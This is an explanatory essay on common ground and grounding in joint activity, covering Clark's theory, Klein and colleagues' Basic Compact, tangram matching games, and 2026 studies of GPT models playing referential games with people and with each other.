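# Common ground and the basic compact in work shared by people and machines

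## What partners in joint activity owe each other

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and believe they share. The idea comes from philosophy and the psychology of language, where it helps explain how speakers can communicate in so few words. In the early 2000s, researchers who study teams began applying it to all kinds of work, including work people do with machines. They use it to explain joint activity, which is an extended set of interdependent actions by parties who intend to work together. Duets, surgical operations and purchases at a shop counter are all joint activities.

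*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) begins with an exchange between two anesthesiologists during surgery to clip an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery of the patient's brain. The attending, who had overall charge, left to look in on another case during a lull before the surgeons exposed the aneurysm. While the attending was away, the patient's heart rate fell. The resident treated the fall and paged the attending, but the treatment overshot and the heart began to race. The attending returned and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic" (beating too fast). The resident answered, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic" (beating too slowly).

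The attending had looked at the monitors on the way in, and remarked on what they showed to invite an explanation. The reply was that the fast heartbeat had followed a slow one. In this operation, the slow heartbeat is the more serious of the two. The pair settled this in ten words, though an outsider needs a paragraph to follow it, and they could go straight on to asking why the heart had slowed.

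Gary Klein worked at the research firm Klein Associates, Paul Feltovich and Jeffrey Bradshaw at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and David Woods at Ohio State University. In a 2005 chapter for a book on organizational simulation, they extend a theory of conversation to coordination in general, drawing on relay races, road traffic and high school football coaching, and then ask what the theory requires of machines. They warn that conversation is an imperfect model for coordination because, although it involves taking turns, it lacks the split-second timing of a relay team and the authority of a coach.

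### From guessing games to conversation

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described games that players win only by matching. Two people each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. Neither side is better, so each player tries to guess what the other will pick while the other does the same. Schelling argued that players look for something in the situation that each can expect the other to notice too. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis built on such games a theory of convention, which he defined as a regularity that people keep to because they expect each other to keep to it. His theory required an exact account of what it is to know something in common, and according to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, scholars generally credit him with the first rigorous one. Robert Stalnaker brought the idea into the study of conversation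 in 1978 and called it common ground.

The psychologist Herbert Clark then made common ground the centre of a theory of how people use language. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) gives the example of himself and his son looking at a conch shell together on a beach. Each might know the shell is there without knowing that the other does, so their separate knowledge is not enough. Clark objects to solving this by adding endless layers, in which each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on, partly because nobody holds that many propositions in their head. Four layers come to 30 propositions for two people, and to 120 once Clark's wife joins them.

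The definition that Clark prefers goes back to Lewis and needs only a shared basis. A proposition *p* is common ground in a group if some basis *b* meets three conditions:

1. everyone in the group has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* shows each of them that all the others have this information too;
3. *b* shows them that *p*.

On the beach, *b* is the scene, with father, son and shell in plain view. An explicit agreement can also serve as *b*. Two people who agree to meet at eight both know that they agreed, and each knows from the agreement where the other expects to be.

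A shared basis matters because people can hold matching beliefs without one. Clark imagines that he and his son both take it as settled that Clark will be home at six. Clark is relying on a note he left that his son never read, and his son is relying on a note of his own that Clark never got. They happen to agree, but neither has good reason to count on it. People can also be wrong about what they share. If Clark takes a shell for a snail shell and his son takes it for a conch, each assuming that the other sees it his way, neither notices the mismatch until Clark mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?" Neither can inspect the common ground itself, so each acts on his own estimate of it.

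Critics have complained that researchers attribute effects to common ground when much less would explain them. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, in the journal *Discourse Processes*, proposes that experiments hold constant the information both people have and vary only whether that information is common ground between them. The operating-room exchange does not meet this standard, because two doctors with the same training and a view of the same monitors might well understand each other without considering what the other knew. The exchange illustrates the theory well but is not evidence for it.

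### Before, so far, and now

Klein and colleagues follow Clark in dividing common ground into three parts. Initial common ground is what the partners bring with them: general knowledge, the conventions of the task, and what they know about each other's training and habits. Public events so far are the history of the activity, including options that are permanently lost (a surgeon cannot undo a cut) and precedents, such as who tends to take the lead or what the team counts as good enough. The current state of the activity is the scene in front of the partners, along with props that display it, like the pieces on a chessboard.

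The exchange over the racing heart draws on all three. Both doctors brought the medical vocabulary and knew which heart rate is the greater danger in this operation. The attending got the current state from the monitors but had missed a stretch of public events, which the resident's reply filled in. Anyone who joins a task late or returns to one has the same gap, and somebody has to work out how to close it.

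Some of the most useful information for partners to share is about themselves. Klein and colleagues list their roles, the routines they can carry out, their skills, their goals, and their "stance", meaning how tired, pressed for time, or torn between priorities they are. The partners do not need identical knowledge. A surgeon and an anesthesiologist see different things in the same patient, and reconciling their views may improve the work, though it takes more effort.

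### Grounding, and the ladder a message climbs

Partners add to their common ground by grounding, the process of establishing that what someone said or did has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give an example from recorded British conversations. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she then answers "no". On their analysis, when the man finished his sentence he had presented some words but had not yet succeeded in asking his question. That contribution was complete once she accepted it by giving him evidence that she understood.

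Under Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion, partners need enough evidence for both to believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. How much they need therefore depends on the purpose. Friends chatting will accept a nod, while two people negotiating a contract test each other's understanding clause by clause. Someone arranging to meet a friend, to use Brennan's example in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, will want stronger evidence of understanding if he hates being stood up in public.

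Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", a reply that fits the question, or the other person's continued attention. They note that many accounts of language assume instead that the listener has understood unless somebody objects. Speakers who looked only for signs of trouble would often conclude, with little reason, that the other person had understood them. This matters because the breakdown that Klein and colleagues regard as fundamental begins when someone stops looking for positive evidence and takes silence as a sign of understanding.

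The joint action ladder ranks evidence of understanding by degree. It has four rungs: the receiver attends to a message, perceives what is in it, understands it and acts on it. Klein and colleagues give the example of an e-mail between two co-authors, which can fail at any rung. A virus may have disabled the receiver's mail system, so the message gets no attention. The receiver may open it in a hurry, check the topic and never read the detail. A receiver who reads every word can still misunderstand it, and one who understands it may not act on it. Clark (1996), in *Grounding*, another chapter of the same book, holds that people have to ground their dealings at all four levels.

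Clark's own top level differs a little, in that the receiver considers a joint project the sender is proposing. Monk, in *Common ground in electronically mediated communication*, retells Clark's story of a drugstore assistant who was checking stock when Clark came to the counter. The assistant said, "I'll be there." Clark could hear and parse each word, but the remark was also a proposal that he wait while the assistant finished. If a listener had understood the sentence but missed the proposal, the exchange would still have failed.

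Each rung depends on the ones below it. Nobody can understand a message without perceiving it, or perceive it without attending to it, so a sender who sees evidence of a high rung can infer the lower ones. If the co-author replies offering an afternoon for a phone call, the e-mail has plainly arrived and made sense. Evidence of a low rung doesn't establish the higher ones, because a message that arrived may be unread, and a message that someone read may have been misunderstood. Klein and colleagues call downward inferences usually benign and upward ones very risky. They also admit that everybody makes upward inferences, since checking every message would leave no time for the work.

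An Army exercise shows how equipment can force people to make upward inferences. The brigade command post had a "common operating picture", a large map display meant to give everyone the same view of the battlefield. When a critical event appeared on it, the commander noticed but could not tell from the display whether a particular staff officer had, and so radioed the officer to point it out. Klein and colleagues conclude that a shared picture can be a useful basis for common ground but does not produce it, and can even do harm when it removes feedback people would otherwise get from each other.

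Some researchers have found Clark's theory hard to apply to real work. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) ran into difficulties when they applied it to a fragment of an abdominal operation recorded with an endoscopic camera. In *Dissecting Common Ground*, Koschmann, LeBaron, Feltovich and colleagues (2001) found the theory's vocabulary useful for this kind of surgery but still had questions about how to interpret parts of the model. Klein and colleagues cite the 2001 study for the warning that people who look at the same scene can falsely believe they are seeing it the same way.

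### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues set two criteria for joint activity. The parties must intend to work together, and their work must be interdependent. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms don't meet these criteria, nor do two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves. The criteria require less than Klein's earlier definition of coordination, which was an attempt to reach a common goal by carrying out a script that everyone understands. Klein and colleagues relaxed that definition because it fits a relay team but not drivers on a highway, who coordinate at high speed with strangers even though they share no goal beyond not hitting each other and no script beyond the rules and customs of the road.

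The first criterion is somewhat hard to apply to the drivers. If merging into traffic counts as intending to work together, the intention can be little more than a readiness to follow the rules and watch for brake lights. Machines can do both, so they might meet this criterion too.

To carry a joint activity through, partners need common ground, interpredictability and directability. Interpredictability means that each party can predict the others' actions and has a duty to be predictable to them. Predicting a partner includes judging how long a job will take them and how hard they will find it. Shared routines help because they make even inaction informative. If a colleague who would normally react to a certain sign is not reacting, the sign is probably absent. Imagining the situation from the partner's side also helps, and works better than assuming that the partner would do what you would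 do. Directability means that partners can redirect each other when conditions change.

None of this happens unless the parties are willing to make the effort, and Klein and colleagues call that commitment the Basic Compact. It is an agreement, usually tacit, with several duties in it:

- to give up some short-term goals of one's own for the sake of the joint activity, as a driver does who slows down so that a second car can follow;
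- to watch for losses of common ground and repair them;
- to acknowledge signals, to indicate how one has understood them, and to show readiness for what comes next;
- to be reasonably predictable;
- to tell the others before dropping out.

Monk finds much the same compact in every conversation. Each speaker has to signal when communication seems to be failing, and to watch for such signals from the other and act on them. The compact does not require goodwill. Klein and colleagues remark that two people in an angry argument keep to it as long as they want the argument to continue. A party can also suspend part of the compact, but has a duty to say so. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car will not follow all the usual rules for a while.

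Klein and colleagues say that partners have to continually reinforce or renew the compact after they first agree to it. Its strength also varies. International peacekeeping missions, for example, may struggle to maintain it because their members are far apart in distance or culture. Some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they cannot carry out anything intricate together.

Defection is also easier to see in some activities than in others. Everyone can see that a relay runner has given up when the runner does not take the baton. On the highway, tailgating and cutting in reveal a defector, but a driver who keeps to the compact produces, in the chapter's phrase, "nothing unusual". This makes it hard to judge whether a quiet partner is still taking part. When someone leaves without a signal, the others carry on as though the compact were in force.

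### The breakdown over the handouts

Klein and colleagues' main example of failure involves two people from their own circle, Gary and Dave. Gary gave a talk on decision making at a conference in Scotland, and someone in the audience asked for the same talk in Vienna a few months later. Gary could not go. Dave could, but he had no time to prepare, and Gary assured him that he could use the Scottish presentation as it was. Gary then asked Veronica, his production associate, to give it to Dave, and she did.

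The day before Dave was due to leave, Gary stopped by and found him under pressure because he still had materials to pull together. Gary was confused and asked whether the presentation had come. Dave said it had, but with big gaps. They went through it slide by slide until Gary asked where the exercise materials were, and Dave said he knew nothing about any exercise. Gary took "the presentation" to mean everything he had used in Scotland, while Veronica took it to mean the slide file. The handouts for the exercise were in a separate text file, and nobody had told her to send that.

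Klein and colleagues call this pattern the fundamental common ground breakdown. It has four steps:

1. Party A believes that party B has some piece of knowledge. Gary believed that Dave had everything he needed.
2. B does not have it, and does not know that he is supposed to. Dave had never heard of the handouts.
3. B therefore does not ask for it.
4. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B has it.

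The fourth step causes the damage, because A takes B's failure to ask as a sign that B knows. When two people merely know different things, they often find out because one of them asks. Here B doesn't ask because B doesn't know there is anything to ask about. A then interprets whatever B says or does on the assumption that B knows, and explains away the oddities with increasingly elaborate stories. The error grows until a coordination surprise, an event that reveals to one party that its picture of the other was wrong. Klein and colleagues observe that people at that moment tend to wonder whether the other person is stupid or crazy. Gary and Dave had their surprise a day early, but many teams have theirs after an accident.

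Gary had asked for the material, Veronica had sent something and Dave had received it. From these low rungs of the ladder, Gary inferred that everyone had understood. It might have helped if Veronica had reported back what she had sent, since the name of a single file might have jogged Gary's memory. But Klein and colleagues doubt that such reports generally do much good, because Veronica would have made one only if she had been unsure, and then she would simply have asked. They think Gary would have done better to explain that he wanted Dave to run the same session in Vienna. This seems right, because someone who knows what the material is for can spot that a piece is missing, even if Gary did not foresee the particular misunderstanding.

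Asking a direct question does not always help either, because the other person may understand it differently and give an honest but misleading answer. In a flight simulator, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make one wing lighter and upset the handling, and asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. After watching the tape, the first officer defended his answer by explaining that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he could hold it level, so he was not in trouble. He had been too busy to follow the discussion and assumed that the others knew about the leak.

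Each story is a single incident, and Klein and colleagues give no figures for how often the pattern occurs, only their judgement that it keeps turning up. Klein and four other researchers had studied a set of such incidents in 2000 and found common ground eroding all the time and needing constant repair. From that work come the reasons why teams lose it:

- the members have little experience of working together;
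- they have access to different data;
- they do not know the reasons behind the leader's instructions;
- they do not realize that others have a heavier workload or different priorities;
- they lose contact unexpectedly, or lack the skill to recover from it;
- they fail to check that messages have got through, and become confused about who knows what.

The fundamental breakdown belongs under the last of these. Klein and colleagues believe that no procedure or documentation will prevent every loss of common ground. Good teams expect these losses and look for them.

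### Can a machine keep the compact?

All these duties fall on people who can notice a puzzled face or a strange pause. Klein and colleagues asked which of these duties an automated agent, meaning any machine that acts on its own within a shared task, could carry out. They concluded in 2004 that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the compact that people make with one another. At best, they could imagine machines that would one day be team members in the way a young child is, taking words too literally and missing nuance.

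They illustrate the gap with a web service for driving directions. It could offer the fastest route, the shortest, or one that avoided highways, but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller knows of the area and which landmarks he or she would recognize. The judgement is more than twenty years old and concerns machines that could not hold a conversation, so it doesn't establish what later machines can do. But the example still identifies the right difficulty, which is knowing what the other party knows.

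The computer scientist William Clancey objected to using the language of teamwork for machines. He held that true collaboration requires a personal project and not just an assigned task, and he preferred to call such machines assistants. Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with this but kept the language of teamwork because it might lead designers to build machines that cause fewer coordination surprises. Designers did take up the idea. *Quenching thirst for human machine teaming guidance*, published by the research organization MITRE, puts common ground first among its design themes. Progress has been uneven, though. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* describes grounding between people and machines as typically one-sided, with the person doing almost all the work and the machine not adjusting to what that person knows or expects.

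Also in 2004, the same four researchers and Robert Hoffman turned the theory into ten challenges for designers. To be a team player, a machine must enter into a Basic Compact, model its partners' intentions and actions, be predictable, be directable, and make its status and intentions clear. It must also interpret its partners' signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention, and help limit the effort that coordination takes.

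Some of these duties are far easier for a machine than others. Announcing a failure takes a signal and a rule for when to send it, and software agents of the time already notified one another this way. Telling a partner something the partner does not know to ask about requires a picture of what the partner knows. Gary misjudged what Dave knew, even though the two had worked closely together. The duties can also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, and Klein has pointed out that the operator may then be less willing to adapt to the machine.

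## Matching pictures: how shared history makes talk cheaper

The two anesthesiologists agreed on their patient's condition in ten words, but nobody knows how many they would have needed as strangers. Psychologists measure how much shared history shortens talk with matching games, in which two people discuss the same unfamiliar pictures several times. Robert Krauss and colleagues devised an early version in the 1960s. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used a later one to work out how two people agree on what to call something.

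### Twelve figures, six times over

Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards, and each card showed a tangram, a silhouette made from the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, started with them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match the director's while the two talked as much as they liked. The experimenters then put both sets into new orders and the pair played again in the same roles, for six trials in all, which took about 25 minutes. Eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates took part.

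The pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the cards, but they needed less effort as the trials went on. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. Most of the drop in words came between the first trial and the second.

For example, one director's description of a single figure got shorter over six trials. On the first trial, the director said the figure looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second, it was "the person ice skating that has two arms?", in a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. The director had dropped the rising tone by the third trial and the mention of arms by the fourth. On the sixth, the director said only, "The ice skater."

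The change from "a person" to "the person" also matters, because on the first trial directors described the figures and did not yet refer to them as things both partners knew. In a pilot with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" straight away, because anyone would recognize those animals. With a tangram, the pair first had to agree on how to see it.

Matchers helped name the figures. One director described a figure as a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's name for it on the next trial. A plain description followed by a plain "okay" was enough for 18 percent of the figures on the first trial and 84 percent by the sixth.

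The falling number of cards within a trial can't fully explain why directors used fewer words. They could plausibly say less as a trial went on, because fewer cards remained to confuse with the right one, and in the first trial their descriptions did shorten by about 4.6 words per position. But if that were the whole explanation, the same decline would appear in every trial, and by the sixth it had shrunk to 0.4 words per position. The names had settled and no longer depended much on which cards were left.

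Practice could also explain the shortening, but Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions less when talking into a tape recorder than when the listener could talk back. Eight pairs of students at one university are a small sample, but later researchers have found the same shortening many times, including in typed conversation.

### Least collaborative effort

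The directors often started with phrases they could tell were inadequate and then added to them, or gave a description in pieces and waited for an "okay" after each. This didn't fit older theories, in which a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will let the listener pick out the right thing.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this with the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that people try to minimize the work both partners do together, from the moment one begins a contribution until both accept it. A speaker can put effort into the first attempt or into fixing it afterwards. Planning a perfect description of a tangram takes time, and the speaker may not know what the listener would find clear. The listener can say at once what is missing from a rough description, so a rough one is better as long as correcting it takes the pair less effort than the extra planning would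 have.

The same principle explains how listeners question a description. If a listener only asks "What?", the speaker has to guess what was unclear. One matcher instead asked, "Putting a shoe on?", so the director knew exactly which part was in doubt.

It also explains why the first trial takes so many words. The pair is working out an agreement it can use again. In 1996, Susan Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary, flexible agreement between particular partners to see a thing in a certain way, which shows in the name they use for it. Unlike a convention in Lewis's sense, a pact belongs to those partners and not to a whole community, so a newcomer who heard "the ice skater" would have to guess which figure it meant. Partners may also keep a name they have settled on when a more efficient one is available.

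### What a medium costs

A rough first attempt saves effort only if the listener can easily interrupt, which depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium, which they call constraints, that affect how people ground what they say. The right-hand column below applies them to a person who types a request to an AI agent (here, a language model that operates software) and gets a reply minutes later.

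| Constraint | Meaning | Person and slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | The partners share the same surroundings | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives a message about when the other produces it | Hardly, if the person sees the work only at the end |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Only if the software lets the person interrupt |
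| Sequentiality | Turns cannot get out of order | Usually, unless the person sends a second request during the wait |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before sending it | Yes |

Face-to-face conversation has only the first six of these, and e-mail has only the last two. A slow agent may have an interface that looks like a chat, but for grounding it is much closer to e-mail.

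When a medium lacks a property, some ways of grounding become harder. Clark and Brennan distinguish eleven kinds of difficulty, which they call costs. The costs of formulation and production fall on the speaker, those of reception and understanding fall on the listener, and the rest fall on both.

| Cost | What it consists of | With the slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning the message and finding words | High, because a full request saves questions later |
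| Production | Speaking, typing or writing | Typing for the person, very little for the agent |
| Reception | Listening or reading, and waiting | Minutes of waiting, then perhaps a long report |
| Understanding | Working out what the words mean in context | The person has to remember what the request was about |
| Start-up | Getting a partner to notice a new exchange | Low |
| Delay | Holding a message back to plan or revise it | None for the person, but the agent's silence could mean work or trouble |
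| Asynchrony | Losing exact timing, as of an "uh huh" | High, because the person cannot object at the moment of an error |
| Speaker change | Handing over the turn | High, so each side puts more into a turn |
| Display | Pointing at things or showing them | Easy with a file or screenshot, impossible with a glance |
| Fault | The consequences of a mistake | High, because the agent may build on it for minutes |
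| Repair | Putting the mistake right | Another full turn, and perhaps work to undo |

People trade off these demands on their time and effort. Suppose the agent could read a request in two ways, a wrong reading would waste a 20-minute job, and asking would delay the work by 5 minutes because the person has turned to something else. Asking first then saves time on average only if the chance of a wrong reading is above one in four. Across a table, the same question takes a few seconds and is nearly always worth asking.

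The person can avoid the problem by writing a fuller request, but they must then foresee what the agent does not know, which Gary failed to do with the handouts. People can also switch to another medium. In Brennan's example of two friends arranging to meet, one may telephone if the other does not answer an e-mail. Someone waiting for an agent often has no quicker channel.

### People paired with AI

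In 2026 several research groups gave matching games to AI models that can take in both pictures and text. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) stayed closest to the 1986 design. Pairs matched 12 baskets over four rounds by typed chat, keeping the same roles throughout. The matcher's screen also showed some baskets not in the director's set. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning (the working-out a model does before it answers) switched off to keep replies quick. The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of person and AI as director and matcher.

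| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Trend per round | Words in round 1 | Trend per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | Up 4 points | About 450 | Down 75 |
| Person and AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change | Highest of the four | No clear change |
| AI and person | 17 | 85% | Down 15 points | About 900 | No clear change |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | Down 5 points | 1,355 | No clear change |

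The human pairs repeated the 1986 result and finished above 90 percent accuracy. When the AI directed a person, accuracy started slightly higher than the human pairs' but fell 15 points a round, which implies roughly 40 percent by the fourth. The AI pairs scored 92, 90, 84 and 77 percent over the four rounds, and their word count stayed near 1,400.

In one session with an AI director, the human matcher spent two rounds working out which of two similar baskets the model meant, asking where a band ran and whether it had a zigzag. In the third round, the model described a different basket, shaped like a cat's head. The matcher placed it and typed "done". In the fourth round, the model described a basket the matcher had already placed. The matcher pointed this out, and the model replied that the placement was correct. A human pair struggling with the same two baskets could call one of them "the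 one we worked hard on last time".

The matcher said "done" honestly in the third round, having understood the description. Neither partner noticed that it described the wrong basket. Some of the collapse therefore comes from a director losing its place in a picture rather than misjudging what a partner knows. But the AI directors also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked, and some matchers who had tried asking questions appeared to give up.

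Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (February 2026) used tangrams and a stricter procedure in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. The director typed one description, the matcher chose a figure, both saw whether it was right, and then they swapped roles. Each of ten figures came up five times. The AI was GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

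Human pairs improved from 81 to 93 percent while their messages shrank from 20 words to 6. Mixed pairs started at 54 percent and reached only about 70 percent by the end, with messages of about 30 words. People tended to name a figure by what it resembled, as people did in 1986, while GPT-5 mostly listed its geometric parts. Both people and models tended to reuse more of a description if it had worked the last time, except when a model was directing a person.

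Jones and colleagues then told the model to use comparisons, keep its messages very short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as short as those in human pairs and accuracy rose a little, but mixed pairs remained well behind, so length and style did not explain the whole gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. With the new instructions, participants took the model for a person 59 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, so many people were working with a partner that seemed to have more in common with them than it did.

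*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adds evidence about repair from a puzzle task in which 40 people worked with GPT-4.1, a considerably older model. A helper who could see a target pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to use and where to put them. Half the helpers could also see the worker's progress. The same pieces appeared in four successive puzzles, so a pair could have learned from experience.

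Pairs of a person and a model solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work, but they did not improve from one puzzle to the next. In one session the person had the model rotate a piece after placing it, and in the next puzzle had to ask for the same rotation again. Another participant asked "is that right?" and the model gave the instruction for the next piece. Pairs of people usually ask and explain more when they cannot see each other's work. The person-model pairs instead made fewer clarifications and repairs, and so left errors uncorrected.

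People did most of the adapting. The software numbered each piece, and the model mentioned these numbers alongside its descriptions. People began to use the numbers too, typing things like "put ID0 on 0,0". This looks like a pact, and it saved typing, but the person had to remember or look up the numbers while the model went on writing full descriptions. Poelitz and colleagues doubt that it reduced the pair's total effort.

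### AI paired with AI

The studies agree on mixed pairs but seemed to conflict on pairs of AIs. In Zeng and colleagues' January experiment, AI pairs got worse. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, their accuracy rose from 56 percent to 99 percent, better than people's, although their messages hardly shortened, from 58 words to 56. With the instructions to be brief, AI pairs were both accurate and concise.

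Members of both teams then looked for the reason together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, June 2026). They ran 40 sessions of the basket game between two copies of GPT-5.2 or two copies of the newer GPT-5.5. Half the sessions used a prompt (the instructions given to a model) like the one from January, which asked for concise but informative messages. The other half used a prompt like Jones and colleagues', which explicitly told the model to shorten its descriptions and get down to a word or two in later rounds.

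Under the general prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 averaged 710, and their word counts fell only modestly over time. The blunt prompt cut these averages by 63 and 76 percent, respectively. By the end, GPT-5.5 was using under three words per basket, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and its accuracy was 97.5 percent. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5 percent in the last round, perhaps because some of its labels had become too short to tell similar baskets apart.

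These models can shorten their descriptions when told to, but they hardly do so when left to work out that it would help. The students in 1986 shortened theirs without being told. Zeng and colleagues are cautious about attributing the models' behavior to the instruction alone, because their two prompts also differed in output format and in how the models were to interact.

Prompting does not explain January's falling accuracy, however, because accuracy stayed high in June under both prompts, including the one copied from January. The June agents ran on corrected code and, unlike the January agents, could look back at the pictures from earlier rounds. This better access to earlier rounds seems a likelier reason for the difference. In a few extra January runs with the reasoning setting turned up, GPT-5.2 pairs also mostly got at least 11 of the 12 baskets right.

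Two AIs may use the same words without having agreed on them, since two copies of one model might describe a figure alike even if they had never interacted. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for this in June with GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting. They compared 45 AI pairs with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recorded tangram games. They also created artificial pairs by combining rounds from two separate games in which speakers described the same figure at about the same stage. Both speakers had seen the figure before, but never with each other. If partners share words because of their history together, the artificial pairs should share fewer words than real ones.

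Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording the partners shared were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. The AI showed no reliable difference, with shared wording in about 98 percent of turns in both real and artificial pairs. The AI pairs identified 95 percent of the figures correctly, so they could do the task without a pact.

The AI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI's messages were about eight times as long as the human ones. Two descriptions of that length will nearly always have something in common, and a measure already at 98 percent has little room to show a partner's influence. A finer measure of how much wording the partners reused showed a modest gap between real and artificial AI pairs. AI pairs also encountered each figure fewer than twice on average, compared with about four times for human pairs, because a game stopped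 as soon as a model gave away the answer. Still, Wang and colleagues found that people had shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while the AI barely had.

The principle of least collaborative effort suggests why models shorten their messages less than people do. People do it because talking and listening take effort. A model has no such reason to save words, and a long message makes more work for whoever has to read it. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples of people shortening their expressions. The models got better at this, even in tasks unlike the training, but still did it less than people. As the researchers point out, the models had learned the pattern without the incentives that produce it in human speakers.

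All these results come from particular models. The newest model in any of the studies is GPT-5.5, which has been paired only with itself, and the newest to play with people is GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

### Do people really track what they share?

Some psychologists dispute Clark's account, including its view of when listeners use common ground. In 2000 Boaz Keysar and colleagues tracked listeners' eyes as a speaker asked them to move objects on a set of shelves. Some compartments were closed on the speaker's side, and the listener knew the speaker could not see into them. When asked for "the small candle", listeners often looked first at a smaller candle that only they could see, and some reached for it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people begin with their own viewpoint and use common ground afterwards to correct mistakes.

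Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell answered in 2003 with a similar experiment. Their listeners favoured the object that both partners could see from the earliest moments, though the hidden one still distracted them. This suggests that common ground is one of several influences from the start. Both sides accept that listeners make self-centred errors. Speakers make them too. Krauss and Susan Fussell found in 1991 that speakers overestimate what others know. Grounding can catch such errors within seconds in conversation, but a person working with a slow agent may act on one for much longer.

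Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that much of this coordination is automatic. Hearing a word makes a person more likely to use it, and partners who talk alike come to think about the situation alike, without either keeping track of what the other knows. This could explain many of the results from matching games, including why Wang and colleagues' real human pairs shared more words than the artificial ones. The artificial pairs were made by joining separate games, which removes the partner's words as well as the shared history.

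In an experiment by Metzing and Brennan (2003), a participant and a partner settled on names for some objects. Later, either that partner or a newcomer used a different name for one of them. Participants were slower to find the object when the old partner switched names than when the newcomer used the same new name. If hearing a word merely made it come to mind more easily, who was speaking should not matter, so people seem to remember whom they agreed on a name with. Clark and Krych (2004) point to research on turn-taking and gesture in which listeners help shape what a speaker says while the speaker is still saying it.

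The results from the AI pairs don't resolve this dispute. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 99 percent accuracy with stable descriptions. Jones and colleagues say this could mean either that the models have some ability to represent what a partner knows, or that partners can settle on shared descriptions without that ability.

Timothy Koschmann and Curtis LeBaron found it hard to apply the theory at all in the operating room. In a matching game, each card gives the analyst a clear beginning and end. Surgeons also communicate by moving instruments and tissue, often while talking about something else, and it is hard to say which movement presents something and which accepts it. Even when people only talk, an "uh huh" that accepts one remark is itself a remark that needs accepting. Clark and Brennan argue that the series stops because some kinds of acceptance, such as continued attention, need no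 acceptance of their own. This avoids an infinite regress but doesn't help an observer find the boundaries between contributions. Poelitz and colleagues had the same problem with typed messages about four puzzle pieces, and labelled each message separately instead of trying to mark those boundaries.

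## Two cars in convoy: can a machine commit to coordinate?

In a matching game, the experimenter decides when the work is over, but most partners have to decide that together. The Basic Compact obliges each partner to tell the other before leaving. Klein and colleagues illustrate this duty with an example simplified from *Teamwork* (1991), in which the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked what acting together involves beyond several people acting at the same time.

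Bob wants to drive home after a party but does not know the way. Alice knows it and is going somewhere near his home, so he could follow her. He will lose her if she speeds through traffic or runs a red light, so she needs to know that he is following. Once she has agreed to a convoy, she drives more slowly, stays behind clusters of traffic, and passes up a shorter route that would be hard to follow.

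Suppose they arrange this through a friend, who tells Alice that Bob will be following her. Bob does not know whether she agreed. When she turns down one side street after another, he may decide she is lost and stop following her, and she then circles back to look for him. Or Bob briefly takes a wrong turn, and Alice drives on because she thinks he now knows the way. Both may believe they are in a convoy, but, like Clark and his son with their two unread notes, they lack a shared basis for believing it. Klein and colleagues conclude that a Basic Compact is hard to arrange by proxy.

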